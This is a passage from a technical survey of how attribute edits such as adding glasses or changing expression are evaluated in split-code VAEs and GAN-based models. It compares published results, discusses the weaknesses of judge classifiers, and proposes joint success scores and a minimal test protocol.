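For the classifier test, Klys and colleagues used the same w for every edit towards a given label: the average w of the validation images with that label. For the conditional VAEs, they set the new label to its usual value of 1. They explain that extreme values would raise the score unfairly. The classifier still detects the attribute when w is so far from the origin that the images are poor. The average is a reasonable compromise because it lies among the codes the decoder was trained on, at least if these codes form a single group. If sunglasses and reading glasses form two groups, the average may fall between them, where the decoder had few training examples.

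The test also gives everyone the same style of glasses because it uses the average. The scores of 99.38 and 100 per cent therefore show that one point in w adds glasses and another removes them. They would be just as high even if all other points in w produced the same glasses. Scoring a transfer would require drawing a different donor for each recipient and checking that the result has the donor's frames.

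The comparison of styles in their pictures is less even. For the CSVAE, they moved through the region of w where the codes of real glasses wearers lie. For the conditional VAEs, they varied the label between 0 and 3, although the training labels were only 0 and 1. The CSVAE's greater variety of glasses is therefore unsurprising, especially since its w has two dimensions trained to describe frames, while the conditional VAE has only the one label.

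### Comparing the edit with a real photograph

The Toronto faces include several photographs of the same person with different expressions, which allows a stricter test. For every pair of expressions, Klys and colleagues took a photograph x of someone with one expression, changed it to the other, and compared the edited image x′ with a real photograph t of that person with the new expression. For this test they chose the point in w, or the label value, that gave the lowest error on the validation set.

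The average squared error between the original and target photographs was 91.2. Editing the originals lowered this error to 75.9 with the plain VAE, 74.3 with each of the two conditional VAEs and 71.1 with the CSVAE. The CSVAE also changed the originals most, with an average squared error of 28.2 between original and edit, compared with 18.3 for the conditional VAE.

A large change is useful only if it goes in the right direction. The three errors are the squared side lengths of a triangle with corners x, x′ and t, so we can calculate how well the change made by the model is aligned with the change in the real photographs:

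```
alignment  =  ( ‖t−x‖² + ‖x′−x‖² − ‖t−x′‖² ) / ( 2 ‖t−x‖ ‖x′−x‖ )
```

This is the cosine of the angle at x. It is 1 for a change in exactly the right direction and 0 for an unrelated one.

| Model | Error from edit to target | Error from original to edit | Reduction in error | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 75.9 | 13.4 | 16.8% | 0.41 |
| Conditional VAE | 74.3 | 18.3 | 18.5% | 0.43 |
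| Conditional VAE with adversary | 74.3 | 18.8 | 18.5% | 0.43 |
| CSVAE | 71.1 | 28.2 | 22.1% | 0.48 |

The CSVAE therefore makes larger changes that are also slightly better aligned, but more than three quarters of the original error remains. Two photographs of a person differ in details such as head position, which no change of expression can predict. Part of the reduction in error may come from blur. When edges in two photographs don't line up, blurring one of them usually lowers the squared error, so an unedited reconstruction might already score below 91.2. Without the unedited reconstruction's score, we cannot say how much of the improvement comes from the new expression.

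This result is hard to combine with the classifier scores because the two tests used a different w. The classifier scores are for edits made with the average w, while the pixel test used the w with the lowest validation error. The images that passed the classifier are therefore not necessarily the ones closest to the real photographs.

Klys and colleagues do not report a test of transfer, but the same data would allow one. One could combine z from x with w from a third photograph, of someone else with the target expression. If w holds the style of a smile, the error should be lower when that person's smile is similar to the one in t than when it is very different.

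### Why the adversary helped in one study and not in the other

When Creswell and colleagues left out the adversary, their removal score fell from 98 to 28 per cent. When Klys and colleagues added an adversary to the conditional VAE, the removal score fell from 88 to 85 per cent for glasses and from 78 to 76 per cent for facial hair. Nobody has run the two setups side by side, so the following explanations are inferences from the published descriptions.

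Klys and colleagues gave the label to the encoder of the ordinary conditional VAE but not to the encoder of the version with an adversary, so their comparison changes both the encoder's input and the use of an adversary. As the example with x = z + w showed, correct inference from the image alone can leak the label into z, while an encoder given the label can correct for it. The adversary may therefore have removed leakage that would not have occurred if the encoder had still received the label. The ablation by Creswell and colleagues isolates the adversary's effect because the encoder receives only the image in both versions.

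The decoders also received different labels. Klys and colleagues gave the decoder the label from the dataset, while Creswell and colleagues gave it the encoder's estimate, which was wrong for about 9 per cent of images when there was no adversary. With an unreliable label, the decoder can reconstruct images better by taking information about the smile from z. An adversary that removes this information leaves the decoder with only the estimate. This would explain much of the difference, and giving the decoder the true label during training would be an easy way to test it.

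The KL weight is a less convincing explanation. Creswell and colleagues used a low weight of 0.005 in the residual network, but their plain network, trained without an adversary at a weight of 0.2, also ignored the label. Klys and colleagues weighted the KL term of z by 0.2 and the reconstruction by 20. This ratio of 0.01 is comparable with the other weights only if both programs sum the pixel errors or both average them. With the adversary, raising the KL weight in the residual network from 0.005 to 0.1 brought the removal score to 100 per cent but increased the reconstruction error from 0.011 to 0.020.

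The architecture and the choice of attribute may also matter. Creswell and colleagues add a network that rewards realistic images, but a decoder can produce these while ignoring the label, since a smiling face is as realistic as a serious one. Smiles also range from faint to broad, which a single bit describes poorly, so z has to encode their strength, and this reveals the label. Glasses frames vary too, but they add strong edges in a predictable place, so a decoder can greatly lower its error by learning to draw them whenever y = 1.

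A classifier score also cannot show everything an adversary does. The adversary might remove a faint outline of the frames that the classifier had not detected. Neither group trained a probe on the finished z, so we don't know how much label information the adversary removed in either case.

The CSVAE combines a separate w with an adversary, but Klys and colleagues did not test it without the adversary. Since the adversary alone did not improve the conditional VAE, most of the CSVAE's lead probably comes from w. Slavutsky and colleagues later ran this comparison on artificial data, although they did not score edits. On the swiss roll, the CSVAE's estimated I(z;w) was 0.016 nats lower with the adversary, but the standard deviation across runs was about 0.024 for both versions, so the difference could easily be chance. On their one-dimensional example, the distance between the encoder's distribution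 for z and the exact posterior fell from 6.65 to 2.85 nats, with standard deviations of 3.5 and 1.1.

### Swapping eighteen attributes together

Joy and colleagues scored actual transfers, which they call characteristic swaps. They encoded two images, combined the w of the first with the z of the second, and decoded the combination. A classifier trained beforehand then assigned label probabilities to both the first image and the decoded image. In a perfect swap, these probabilities would be the same. The score is the average difference in log probability, so lower is better.

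| Model | CelebA, 0.4% of labels | CelebA, all labels | Chest X-rays, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCVAE | 1.177 | 0.758 | 1.084 |
| M2 | 2.118 | 1.143 | 1.415 |
| DIVA, adapted to attributes | 1.489 | 0.941 | 1.259 |
| MVAE | 2.114 | 2.121 | 1.601 |

The last model, the multimodal VAE (MVAE), treats the labels as a second kind of data alongside the image. According to Joy and colleagues, swapping attributes has effectively no influence on its output, so its score of about 2.1 on CelebA serves as a baseline for a w that has no effect. With all labels, the CCVAE closes 64 per cent of the gap between that score and a perfect zero, the adapted DIVA 56 per cent and M2 46 per cent. With labels for only 0.4 per cent of the images, M2 does no better than the MVAE, even though its own classifier predicts the attributes with 79 per cent accuracy.

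M2 can transfer only the label values, whereas the CCVAE has a continuous number for each attribute. In the published pictures, the CCVAE preserved the donor's skin tone and hair colour more precisely, while M2 kept only the general category. The score reflects this difference indirectly, because a classifier may be more confident about a broad smile than a faint one. Transferring the strength of the smile then brings the probabilities closer together. But a classifier can give the same probability to two pairs of glasses with quite different frames, and the score would not distinguish them.

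The swap also moves all 18 attributes at once, including gender, age, hair colour and heavy make-up, so the result looks largely like the donor in front of the recipient's background. If the glasses block also held some information about the donor's age, the test would not show it, because the swap transfers the age block too. We therefore can't tell from the score whether one could transfer the glasses alone.

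For single attributes, Joy and colleagues used switches, changing one block at a time and recording how the classifier's log probability changed for every label. The diagonal of the resulting 18-by-18 table shows the intended changes, and the other entries show side effects. A clean model would have large values on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The CCVAE's single edits looked subtle. Joy and colleagues attribute this to drawing the new code from p(w|y), which mostly gives values near the class average, and they got more striking changes by moving further along the coordinate. As with the CSVAE, the strength of an edit depends on the chosen point as well as on the model.

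The CCVAE lost its advantage when the models generated new faces from labels instead of editing existing ones. With all labels available, the classifier found the requested values in 59.6 per cent of cases for the CCVAE and 61.1 per cent for M2. The other two models scored 50.1 per cent, no better than guessing. A generated face only has to match the requested label, in any form, so a continuous w helps less in this task. The low scores show that neither the CCVAE nor M2 controlled the attributes of newly generated faces well.

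### Automatic and human scores for attribute pairs

Li and colleagues tested their matrix subspace projection only on switches, since its w holds little more than the label values. These tests are demanding in a different way, because many require pairs of attributes that rarely occur together. A classifier then checks the results. Its scores below are percentages, and the last row is the unweighted mean over all 20 pairs tested.

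| Requested pair | Matrix subspace projection | Fader Network | AttGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, black hair | 82 | 21 | 32 |
| No glasses, black hair | 74 | 38 | 53 |
| Glasses, golden hair | 77 | 19 | 33 |
| No glasses, golden hair | 86 | 36 | 79 |
| Man, make-up | 52 | 2 | 35 |
| Woman, bald | 29 | 1 | 17 |
| Mean of 20 pairs | 74 | 30 | 41 |

Training on all 40 attributes at once put the other two models at a disadvantage, as in the test with bearded women. The rare pairs are difficult for the projection method too. It made women bald in only 29 per cent of attempts and put make-up on men in about half.

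Li and colleagues also measured side effects by changing one attribute and recording how much the classifier's score for a related one changed. Changing the gender altered the beard score by 0.01 for their method, 0.28 for the Fader Network and 0.09 for AttGAN. Changing the smile altered the open-mouth score by 0.01, 0.20 and 0.07, respectively. Their method had the smallest side effects in five of the six tests. The exception was changing the beard, which altered the gender score by 0.07 with their method and 0.02 with AttGAN. Because a model that returns the image unchanged has no side effects, they advise reading these numbers together with the success rates, on which their method also does well.

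Human raters agreed with the classifier about the ranking. Fifty people each looked at 40 sets of four images, knew which attributes each image was supposed to have, and rated how well it showed them:

| Attributes | Rating | Matrix subspace projection | Fader Network | AttGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth and smile | Perfect | 68.3% | 36.7% | 47.5% |
| Open mouth and smile | Unrecognisable or unchanged | 26.8% | 42.5% | 37.2% |
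| Gender and beard | Perfect | 74.4% | 38.3% | 55.9% |
| Gender and beard | Unrecognisable or unchanged | 14.0% | 53.3% | 32.9% |

The remaining ratings were "recognisable". Since the raters knew the intended attributes, they may have been more generous than people who had to name the attributes themselves. This applies to all three methods, so it should affect their ranking less than the absolute percentages. For smiles and open mouths, more than a quarter of the edits failed even with the best method.

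In a separate test of image quality, raters compared unedited reconstructions with images in which one or two random attributes had changed. For the version with sharpened images, raters found both equally good in 66.9 per cent of judgements, preferred the reconstruction in 17.9 per cent and preferred the edited image in 15.2 per cent. The edits hardly reduced the quality, but Li and colleagues had filtered out conflicting combinations such as women with beards, so the test left out some of the edits that are hardest to draw.

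## Where classifier scores mislead and what to measure with them

A model can score well with a judge classifier and still ruin the image, make the face look older, or put the same glasses on every face. Each of these failures needs its own measurement.

### Exaggerated edits

Klys and colleagues used the average w because extreme values pass the classifier even when they ruin the image. But using the average does not make different models comparable, because the average w of a CSVAE and a label of 1 in a conditional VAE may produce edits of different strength. The stronger edit tends to score better with the classifier but probably worse on every other measure.

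*SCOUT* (2026), which edits the codes of face recognition networks, deals with this by varying the strength of every method and comparing identity preservation at the same average gain in the attribute. For a split code, one can move w in steps from its average for faces without glasses to its average for faces with glasses and beyond, record the judge's probability of glasses and the similarity to the original person at each step, and compare models at equal gains.

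Editing strength also matters when researchers choose between versions of a model. In *When the Edit Changes the Patient*, Posada, Karbole and colleagues (2026) edited retinal scans to show different stages of an eye disease. They selected settings once by realism and editing success alone, and once with identity preservation included. For two of the three methods, including identity preservation led them to select weaker edits, which preserved identity better with little loss of realism or editing success.

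A stronger edit can also strengthen attributes that nobody asked to change. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes this "attribute amplification" in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. These models often apply one strength setting to all labels, so Xia and colleagues use a separate setting for the edited attribute. The equivalent mistake in a conditional VAE would be to multiply every label by 2 instead of only the glasses label.

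### Weaknesses of the judge

According to *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025), an earlier method for making young faces look old put dark patches on some women's chins, because beards and age are correlated among the men in the data. A classifier that has learned the same correlation could score these faces as older because of the patches.

Testing the classifier on real photographs of each combination of attributes can show whether its errors on one attribute depend on another. Suppose it wrongly detects glasses on 2 per cent of young faces without glasses and 30 per cent of old ones. A model that only ages young faces, without adding glasses, could then raise its score for adding glasses from 2 to 30 per cent. Training the classifier on balanced or reweighted data reduces the difference between these error rates.

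A classifier that is accurate on photographs may be less accurate on VAE output, which is usually blurrier. It may miss thin glasses frames or mistake a smudge around the eyes for glasses. Testing it on real photographs blurred to about the same softness as the reconstructions gives a better estimate of its error rate on VAE output.

A second classifier with a different architecture can reveal errors specific to the first. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a convolutional network and a transformer to compare how often attributes appear in real and generated faces. The measured differences depended on the classifier, especially for attributes that lie on a spectrum. With the convolutional classifier on CelebA, the frequency of these attributes differed between real and generated faces by at least 3.25 percentage points on average,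 while differences for the other attributes were as low as 0.71.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to where the classifier's threshold lies. If many faces score near the threshold, a slight change in the images moves many scores across it. A smile edit could therefore change many classifications while barely changing the mouths. Classifications of glasses should be less sensitive, since few photographs are borderline. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs can still learn the same mistaken association with wrinkles, so adding a second architecture does not replace the test on attribute combinations.

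The judge should also play no part in producing the edits. If the same model selects and scores them, the selected edits may be ones that it mistakenly scores too highly. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) uses one vision-language model (a network that answers questions about images) to select edits and a different one to score them.

### Average glasses and the donor's glasses

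Using the average w can also hide a failure to encode the style of the glasses in w, because the classifier accepts the same glasses on everyone. Measuring how much the glasses vary between edited images would help detect this failure, but the variation may come from the recipient's z, as in the Fader Network.

A grid of edits can show whether the style of the glasses comes from w or z. The grid combines the w of each of, say, ten donors with the z of each of ten recipients, and the glasses in the resulting 100 images are described by features such as frame thickness and tint. If w determines the style, these features vary between donors and stay similar across recipients, and the reverse holds if z determines it.

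The same grid can be used for a matching test. For each edited image, a network compares only the frames and picks the most similar glasses from the ten donors. Random guessing finds the right donor 10 per cent of the time, and a model that gives everyone the same glasses does no better. The comparison should exclude the skin and eyes as far as possible, because a w that also transfers the donor's face would otherwise make the match easier.

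### Changes to the rest of the image

Additional classifiers can check whether an edit leaves other attributes unchanged. In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024) edited smiles and glasses on CelebA with a conditional VAE, a hierarchical VAE (which has several layers of latent codes) and a generative adversarial network (GAN). For glasses they report the F1 score, which combines the share of the classifier's glasses detections that are correct with the share of expected glasses that it detects. The reconstruction columns compare unedited reconstructions with the originals, and LPIPS measures the distance between images using a neural network's features.

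| Model | F1 for glasses after editing glasses | F1 for glasses after editing the smile | FID | Pixel error of reconstruction | LPIPS of reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.81 | 0.94 | 66.4 | 127.8 | 0.295 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.98 | 0.88 | 22.0 | 129.4 | 0.063 |
| GAN | 0.89 | 0.96 | 31.6 | 115.3 | 0.290 |

The hierarchical VAE was best at editing glasses but had the lowest score for leaving them unchanged during a smile edit. The ranking in the second column is uncertain because the reported spreads are 0.03 to 0.06, but it would fit how Melistas and colleagues trained this model. The model initially ignored its label input, so they trained it further with classifiers. Xia and colleagues note that earlier work had linked such training to attribute amplification.

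The table also shows why pixel error is a poor measure of preservation. The GAN reconstructs faces best by pixel error and the hierarchical VAE worst, but the hierarchical VAE is far ahead by LPIPS. The published pictures agree with LPIPS, since the GAN noticeably alters faces and backgrounds in them. Realism does not guarantee preservation either, since the GAN had the best FID in a second experiment with more attributes but still changed the person and background.

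To measure preservation, *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* compares the judge's probabilities before and after the edit for each attribute that should not change, and averages the absolute differences. The signed differences are also useful to report because they show the direction of a systematic change. For example, *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) rates changes in skin tone from 1 (much darker) through 3 (no change) to 5 (much lighter). If half the edits darken the skin and half lighten it by the same amount, the average rating is 3 even though every face has changed. If all the edits lighten it, the absolute difference does not show the direction.

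An edit's side effects can be larger than the error in the edit itself. *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025) changed the volume of one brain region at a time. For four of these regions, every model tested had larger errors on the volumes that should have stayed the same than on the edited volume.

### Identity

Classifiers for gender, age and hair can all give the right answer even when editing has turned the face into a different person's. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) therefore uses a face recognition network to turn each face into a list of numbers before and after editing, and measures how similar the two lists are.

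Changing the attribute can itself lower this similarity. *Alterbute* (2026), which edits properties of objects such as their colour or material, notes that similarity scores from general-purpose image networks can fall even when people would still recognise the same object. Glasses hide part of the eyes, so some loss of similarity is normal. Comparing real photographs of the same person with and without glasses shows how much loss to expect.

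Posada and colleagues used real pairs in a similar way. They trained a network to decide whether two retinal scans show the same eye and set its threshold so that it accepted at most 0.1 per cent of pairs from different eyes. They then scored an edit only if the network matched two real scans of that eye. This avoids counting the network's errors against the edit, but it also excludes the eyes that are hardest to recognise.

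Four clinically trained readers checked the result, each judging 240 pairs of scans without knowing the editing method. Sixty of the pairs contained only real scans, as a baseline for how well the readers could recognise an eye without editing. For two methods, the readers did about as well on edited scans as on real ones. For the third, they more often judged the edited scan to come from a different eye, although the images looked realistic.

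Posada and colleagues also measure whether an edit changes the image in the same direction as the real change in that patient. With e(x) for the embedding of an image by a pretrained network, x′ for the edit and t for the real later scan, the score is

```
cosine between  e(t) − e(x)  and  e(x′) − e(x)
```

This is the alignment calculated earlier for the Toronto faces, with embeddings instead of pixels. It should be less sensitive to small shifts in head position, but it also requires a real photograph of the result.

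Two common tests check whether a model can reconstruct an image without editing it, and whether it can restore the image after an edit is made and reversed. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) notes that a model that returns every image unchanged gets a perfect score on both. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) found a similar problem in trained models, where the setting with the best reconstructions had low editing success.

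### Probes and mutual information

Image tests do not show information in w and z that the decoder ignores, so probes on both codes are still necessary. Probes should test whether z predicts the label and, among wearers only, the style of the glasses. The second test could reveal a coordinate that encodes both frames and eyebrows. Probes should also test whether w predicts age among wearers, to check whether w contains information about more than glasses.

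A probe, like an adversary, gives only a lower bound on leakage. With g for the information that it misses,

```
I(y;z)  =  H(y)  −  cross-entropy of the probe  +  g
```

Suppose H(y) is 0.64 nats, as in the CelebA glasses data, and the probe's cross-entropy is 0.55 on model A and 0.60 on model B. The leakage is then 0.09 + g for A and 0.04 + g for B, where g is the information the probe misses and may differ between the models. B leaks only 0.04 nats if its g is zero, but it leaks less than A as long as its g exceeds A's by less than 0.05 nats. If the probe misses about as much in both models, the ranking is therefore right even though both estimates are too low.

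Rankings of training methods can still be wrong if one method makes the label hard to detect only for the kind of probe in use. The MMD penalty, for example, looked much better under a linear probe than under a nonlinear one. Slavutsky and colleagues argue that their weak classifier gives a lower bound on I(y;z), and that maximising the bound also maximises the information. But controlling leakage means reducing the information, and lowering a lower bound does not ensure that the true value falls.

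Estimators that do not use a classifier can overestimate or underestimate leakage, and the error depends on the number of dimensions and samples. Comparisons should therefore use the same code size and number of images. As with the MMD, shuffling the labels gives the estimate to expect when there is no leakage. Adding a noisy copy of the label to z shows whether the estimator detects a leak of known size.

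### A benchmark that swaps parts of the code

Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, tested six models on videos, music and air-quality records with several labelled factors each, such as an animated character's hair, clothes and movement. Their main swap test, for video and music, works as follows:

1. Find the part of the code that belongs to each factor.
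2. Keep that part fixed for one factor and randomly change the parts for all others.
3. Decode the result and let a judge identify the value of every factor.
4. Repeat this for each factor.

The judge should always identify the original value of the fixed factor and do no better than chance on the others. The final score averages the accuracy on the fixed factors with a measure of how close the other accuracies are to chance.

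This average has a high floor. In one of the datasets, dSprites-Static, the six factors have between three and nine possible values, so a model that gave every factor a random value would keep the fixed factor in 20 per cent of cases on average. It would also get the maximum score for changing the others, which brings its average to 0.60. The table compares this floor, which assumes that each factor's values are equally common, with the reported scores.

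| Dataset | Random values | Plain VAE | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprites (animated characters) | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| 3D Shapes (objects in a room) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| dSprites-Static (flat shapes) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| dSprites-Dynamic (moving flat shapes) | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| dMelodies-WAV (music) | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The plain VAE's score of 0.60 on dSprites-Static is therefore not evidence of separation. The model scored 0.00 on a separate measure of whether each part of the code affects only one factor. On the music data, even the best model was barely above the floor. Barami and colleagues acknowledge that the score is biased upwards and suggest using a weighted geometric mean instead. With equal weights, this would lower the score for random values on dSprites-Static from 0.60 to about 0.45. Also subtracting chance from the accuracy on the fixed factor would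 lower it to zero.

They also tried the vision-language model GPT-4o as a judge and compared its labels with human labels on 100 real videos of people talking. The two agreed on glasses in 99 per cent of cases, on facial hair in 95, on age group in 65 and on shirt colour in 63. The agreement on glasses is encouraging, but the videos were unedited, so the test did not measure how well GPT-4o judges blurry or incomplete edits.

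In a second check, GPT-4o supplied all the labels for the evaluation, including those used to find each factor's part of the code. The best model's swap score fell from 0.94 to 0.76 on Sprites and from 0.93 to 0.74 on 3D Shapes. Barami and colleagues report that the models' ranking by the average of four measures hardly changed. When ranked by swap score alone, the models kept the same order on Sprites, but on 3D Shapes one model rose from last to third, and the rank correlation was only 0.6. Changing the judge can therefore affect rankings as well as scores.

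### Counting successes jointly

Separate averages for editing and preservation do not show whether the same images pass both tests. George, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, use a joint score in a privacy study. They changed the embeddings of 500 faces per direction to alter the apparent gender, then counted an attempt as successful only if a classifier found the new gender and the embedding stayed close enough to the original to pass as the same person. The results for changing women to men include:

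| Network | Identity kept | Gender changed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trained on images and captions | 100.0% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| DINOv2, trained on images alone, after removal of identity information | 96.2% | 30.2% | 28.8% |
| ArcFace, a face recognition network | 99.8% | 81.2% | 81.2% |

For CLIP, the first two columns average 54.6 per cent, although more than nine in ten attempts failed. George and colleagues did not decode the changed embeddings into images, so their numbers do not measure visible quality, but the same count can also be used for edited photographs.

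Suppose a model changes the label in 95 of 100 edits and preserves the person in 90. Five edits fail the first test and ten fail the second. If these are all different images, 15 edits fail and 85 succeed on both. If the five are among the ten, only ten fail and 90 succeed. In general, with F for the percentage of changed labels, P for the percentage of preserved identities and J for joint success,

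```
max( 0, F + P − 100 )  ≤  J  ≤  min( F, P )
```

Multiplying the two success rates, 90 and 95 per cent, gives a joint success rate of 85.5 per cent, but this is correct only if the failures are independent, and often they aren't. Joint success falls towards 85 per cent when the decoder leaves some images unchanged, because those images fail the edit test but still preserve the person. It rises towards 90 per cent when the decoder turns some faces into blurs, because those images fail both tests. The average of the two rates, 92.5 per cent, is too high because joint success can't exceed the lower rate.

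Zhan, Gu and Fang (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Emotion Editing*, score finished images jointly on emotion and similarity to the original. Of 400 images edited with their method, 91.75 per cent showed the requested emotion, but only 83.25 per cent also stayed similar enough to the original. The difference is 34 images in which the edit produced the emotion but changed the content too much. Zhan and colleagues selected the 400 requests afterwards, so both percentages may be higher than on a random sample. The joint percentage also depends on the similarity threshold of 0.80, and reporting it at several thresholds avoids relying on one choice.

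### A minimal test

For a split between glasses and the rest of the face, a reasonable minimum is:

1. **Select the images.** Use photographs that neither the model nor the judges have seen. Keep only those where both judges agree with the label, and report the number of wearers and non-wearers separately.
2. **Score unedited reconstructions.** Encode and decode every photograph without an edit, and apply all the image measures below as a baseline.
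3. **Edit in both directions.** Give each recipient the w of a different, randomly chosen donor with the opposite label. Report edits with the average w separately.
4. **Count changed labels.** Use two judges with different architectures that had no part in training or selecting the model. Give the results for adding and removing glasses separately, next to those for the reconstructions.
5. **Measure preservation.** Compare age, gender, hair and expression before and after the edit, with both signed and absolute differences. Measure identity with a face recognition network whose threshold comes from real pairs with and without glasses.
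6. **Count joint successes.** An edit passes only if the label changes, the other attributes stay within a limit set in advance, and the identity holds.
7. **Check the style and quality.** When adding glasses, test how often the frames match the right donor. Report FID, and let people who don't know which model made an image rate a sample that includes real photographs.
8. **Probe the codes.** Train new probes on frozen w and z for the label, the style of the glasses and the other attributes, using the same version of the codes as the edits.

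With 500 edits in one direction and a success rate of 90 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. Smaller differences between models may be due to chance, although editing the same photographs with the same donors in each model makes the comparison more precise.

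## Splits built on pretrained encoders and stronger image generators

VAEs tend to produce blurred faces because squared reconstruction error favours averages, as in the faint pseudo-glasses that DisCoVR generates from z alone. If the code doesn't specify exactly where the edge of a glasses frame lies, the decoder minimises its expected error by drawing a grey average of dark frame and bright skin. The code could record the exact edge, but the KL term penalises each detail it records.

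Generators trained for realism can't use this compromise, since a smeared edge makes an image easy to recognise as artificial. Some recent models therefore keep the two codes w and z but use a pretrained encoder and generator. Training is mainly for the networks in between, which split the code.

### Contrastive analysis

These models do contrastive analysis, in which the only label is which of two datasets an image comes from. If the background set contains portraits without glasses and the target set contains portraits with them, the dataset label is the same as y. The approach also suits attributes that nobody can describe in advance, such as whatever distinguishes patients' brain scans from those of healthy people. According to *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026), most work in the field assumes that only one of the two sets has a pattern of its own.

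Abid and Zou (2019), in *Contrastive Variational Autoencoder Enhances Salient Features*, introduced the contrastive VAE (cVAE). It has one encoder for w, one for z and a single decoder, and maximises the sum of two bounds:

```
target image:       E[ log p(x|w,z) ]  −  KL( q(w|x) ‖ p(w) )  −  KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )
background image:   E[ log p(x|0,z) ]  −  KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )
```

Both priors are standard Gaussians. The decoder always receives w = 0 for background images, so it learns to generate faces without glasses when w = 0, and w is meant to encode the features found only in the target set. This resembles a CSVAE in which the Gaussian for people without glasses has shrunk to a single point.

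The objective does not guarantee this result. The encoder can still represent Ana's glasses in z, so setting her w to zero may leave them in place, as in a conditional VAE that ignores its label. *Moment Matching Deep Contrastive Latent Variable Models* (2022) makes the same criticism of earlier contrastive VAEs and introduces the MM-cVAE, which adds an MMD penalty.

Abid and Zou also add a term to make w and z independent. As in Funke and colleagues' method, a classifier learns to distinguish real pairs of codes from shuffled ones. But their classifier is a logistic regression on the two codes placed side by side, so it cannot detect dependence between them. Shuffling leaves the average of every coordinate unchanged, and when two groups have equal averages, the best logistic regression gives every pair a probability of one half. Abid and Zou report that the term improved their results, but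 the improvement can't come from measuring dependence accurately.

On CelebA, Abid and Zou's model learned two numbers for w. One changed the direction of the glasses, and the other changed their transparency or presence. When they set z to zero to show only the attribute, mostly the glasses remained. In the same test with caps, some facial features remained too, and they suggest that these features may be correlated with wearing a cap.

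### Splitting the code of a face generator

He and colleagues based their glasses swaps on StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates realistic faces. A pretrained encoder called pSp turns a photograph into a code h of 18 × 512 numbers, from which StyleGAN2 draws the face. Both networks stay frozen. The new part is a separating network with two branches, which calculate z and w from h. The two codes have the same size as h and should add up to it:

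```
background:   ‖ z − h ‖²  +  ‖ w ‖²
target:       ‖ z + w − h ‖²
```

Further losses compare the generated image with the photograph by pixels, by LPIPS and by a face recognition network.

Setting z = h and w = 0 for every image would satisfy all these losses, so He and colleagues add two adversaries. One predicts from z which dataset the image came from, and the other tries to reconstruct w from z. (The printed formula for the dataset adversary has the wrong sign and would train it to make mistakes.) The separating network first trains for 130,000 steps without them. The adversaries then train for 500 epochs on its codes, and again after every 5,000 further steps. This gives them far more time to adapt to the separating network than the single gradient step that Lample and colleagues used.

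To add Ana's glasses to Carl, the generator receives z from Carl and w from Ana. To remove hers, it receives her z and Carl's w, which should be close to zero:

```
add:      G( z_Carl + w_Ana )
remove:   G( z_Ana + w_Carl )
```

The code h loses details such as earrings and background patterns, so a second stage restores them. It measures how the swap changes the generator's intermediate features, a grid of 64 × 64 positions with 512 numbers each. A trained adapter then applies this change to features taken from the photograph.

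The table gives results for FFHQ, a collection of high-quality face photographs. The highest possible identity score is 1. He and colleagues also tried splitting the internal codes of two diffusion models.

| Model | Identity, unedited face without glasses | Identity after adding glasses | FID after adding glasses | Intended label found, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-cVAE | 0.12 | 0.09 | 166.0 | not reported |
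| Double InfoGAN, a GAN trained from scratch | 0.28 | 0.16 | 58.9 | not reported |
| Split of a diffusion autoencoder | 0.73 | 0.57 | 39.1 | 90.9% |
| Split inside a diffusion network | 0.84 | 0.60 | 36.7 | 81.3% |
| Split of StyleGAN2 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 46.7 | 97.5% |
| Split of StyleGAN2 with restored detail | 0.99 | 0.80 | 23.3 | 97.4% |

The MM-cVAE's faces are hardly recognisable as the same person even before editing, so we can learn little about its codes from its swaps. The improvement from pretrained parts is large, but the identity scores probably overstate it somewhat, because the face recognition network that computes them was also part of the new models' training loss. The 0.99 in the last row isn't evidence of a good split, because that version generates unedited images from the photograph's own features and bypasses w and z entirely.

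Other attributes were harder to swap. On CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA, the judge found the intended label in only 76 per cent of swaps for both smiles and gender. The diffusion versions have no adversaries, since adding them often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. They take 7 to 25 seconds to reconstruct an image, compared with 0.18 seconds for the refined StyleGAN2 version.

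Of the single-direction method's two edits, the one that failed was probably removing glasses. In the same experiments, its images after removal had an FID of 22.1 against real photographs with glasses and 32.1 against photographs without, so the edited faces were still more like faces with glasses.

### SAGE: a code with more numbers than the image

*SAGE* (Liang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a vision network instead of a face generator. Its frozen encoder, DINOv3, learned general visual features without labels, and a frozen decoder rebuilds images from those features. The code h is a 16 × 16 grid with 1,024 numbers at each position. That makes 262,144 numbers, more than the 196,608 pixel values in a 256 × 256 colour image. Two trainable encoders calculate z and w from h, each the same size as h, and the decoder receives their sum.

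With a w this large, nothing about its size prevents it from holding the whole face. Liang and colleagues rely on training losses instead:

1. **Reconstruction.** The decoder must rebuild background images from z alone and target images from z + w.
2. **Swapping.** The model decodes target images without their w, and background images with a w from a target image. Two discriminators compare the results with reconstructions of real background and target images, and the encoders learn to make them indistinguishable.
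3. **Sparsity.** One penalty pushes w towards zero for background images. Another pushes as many values of w as possible to zero for target images, which discourages it from storing the face.
4. **Recovery.** The encoders must recover the original z and w from a swapped image, and also directly from the sum of two codes. Without this, w could hold one generic pair of glasses that satisfies the discriminators.
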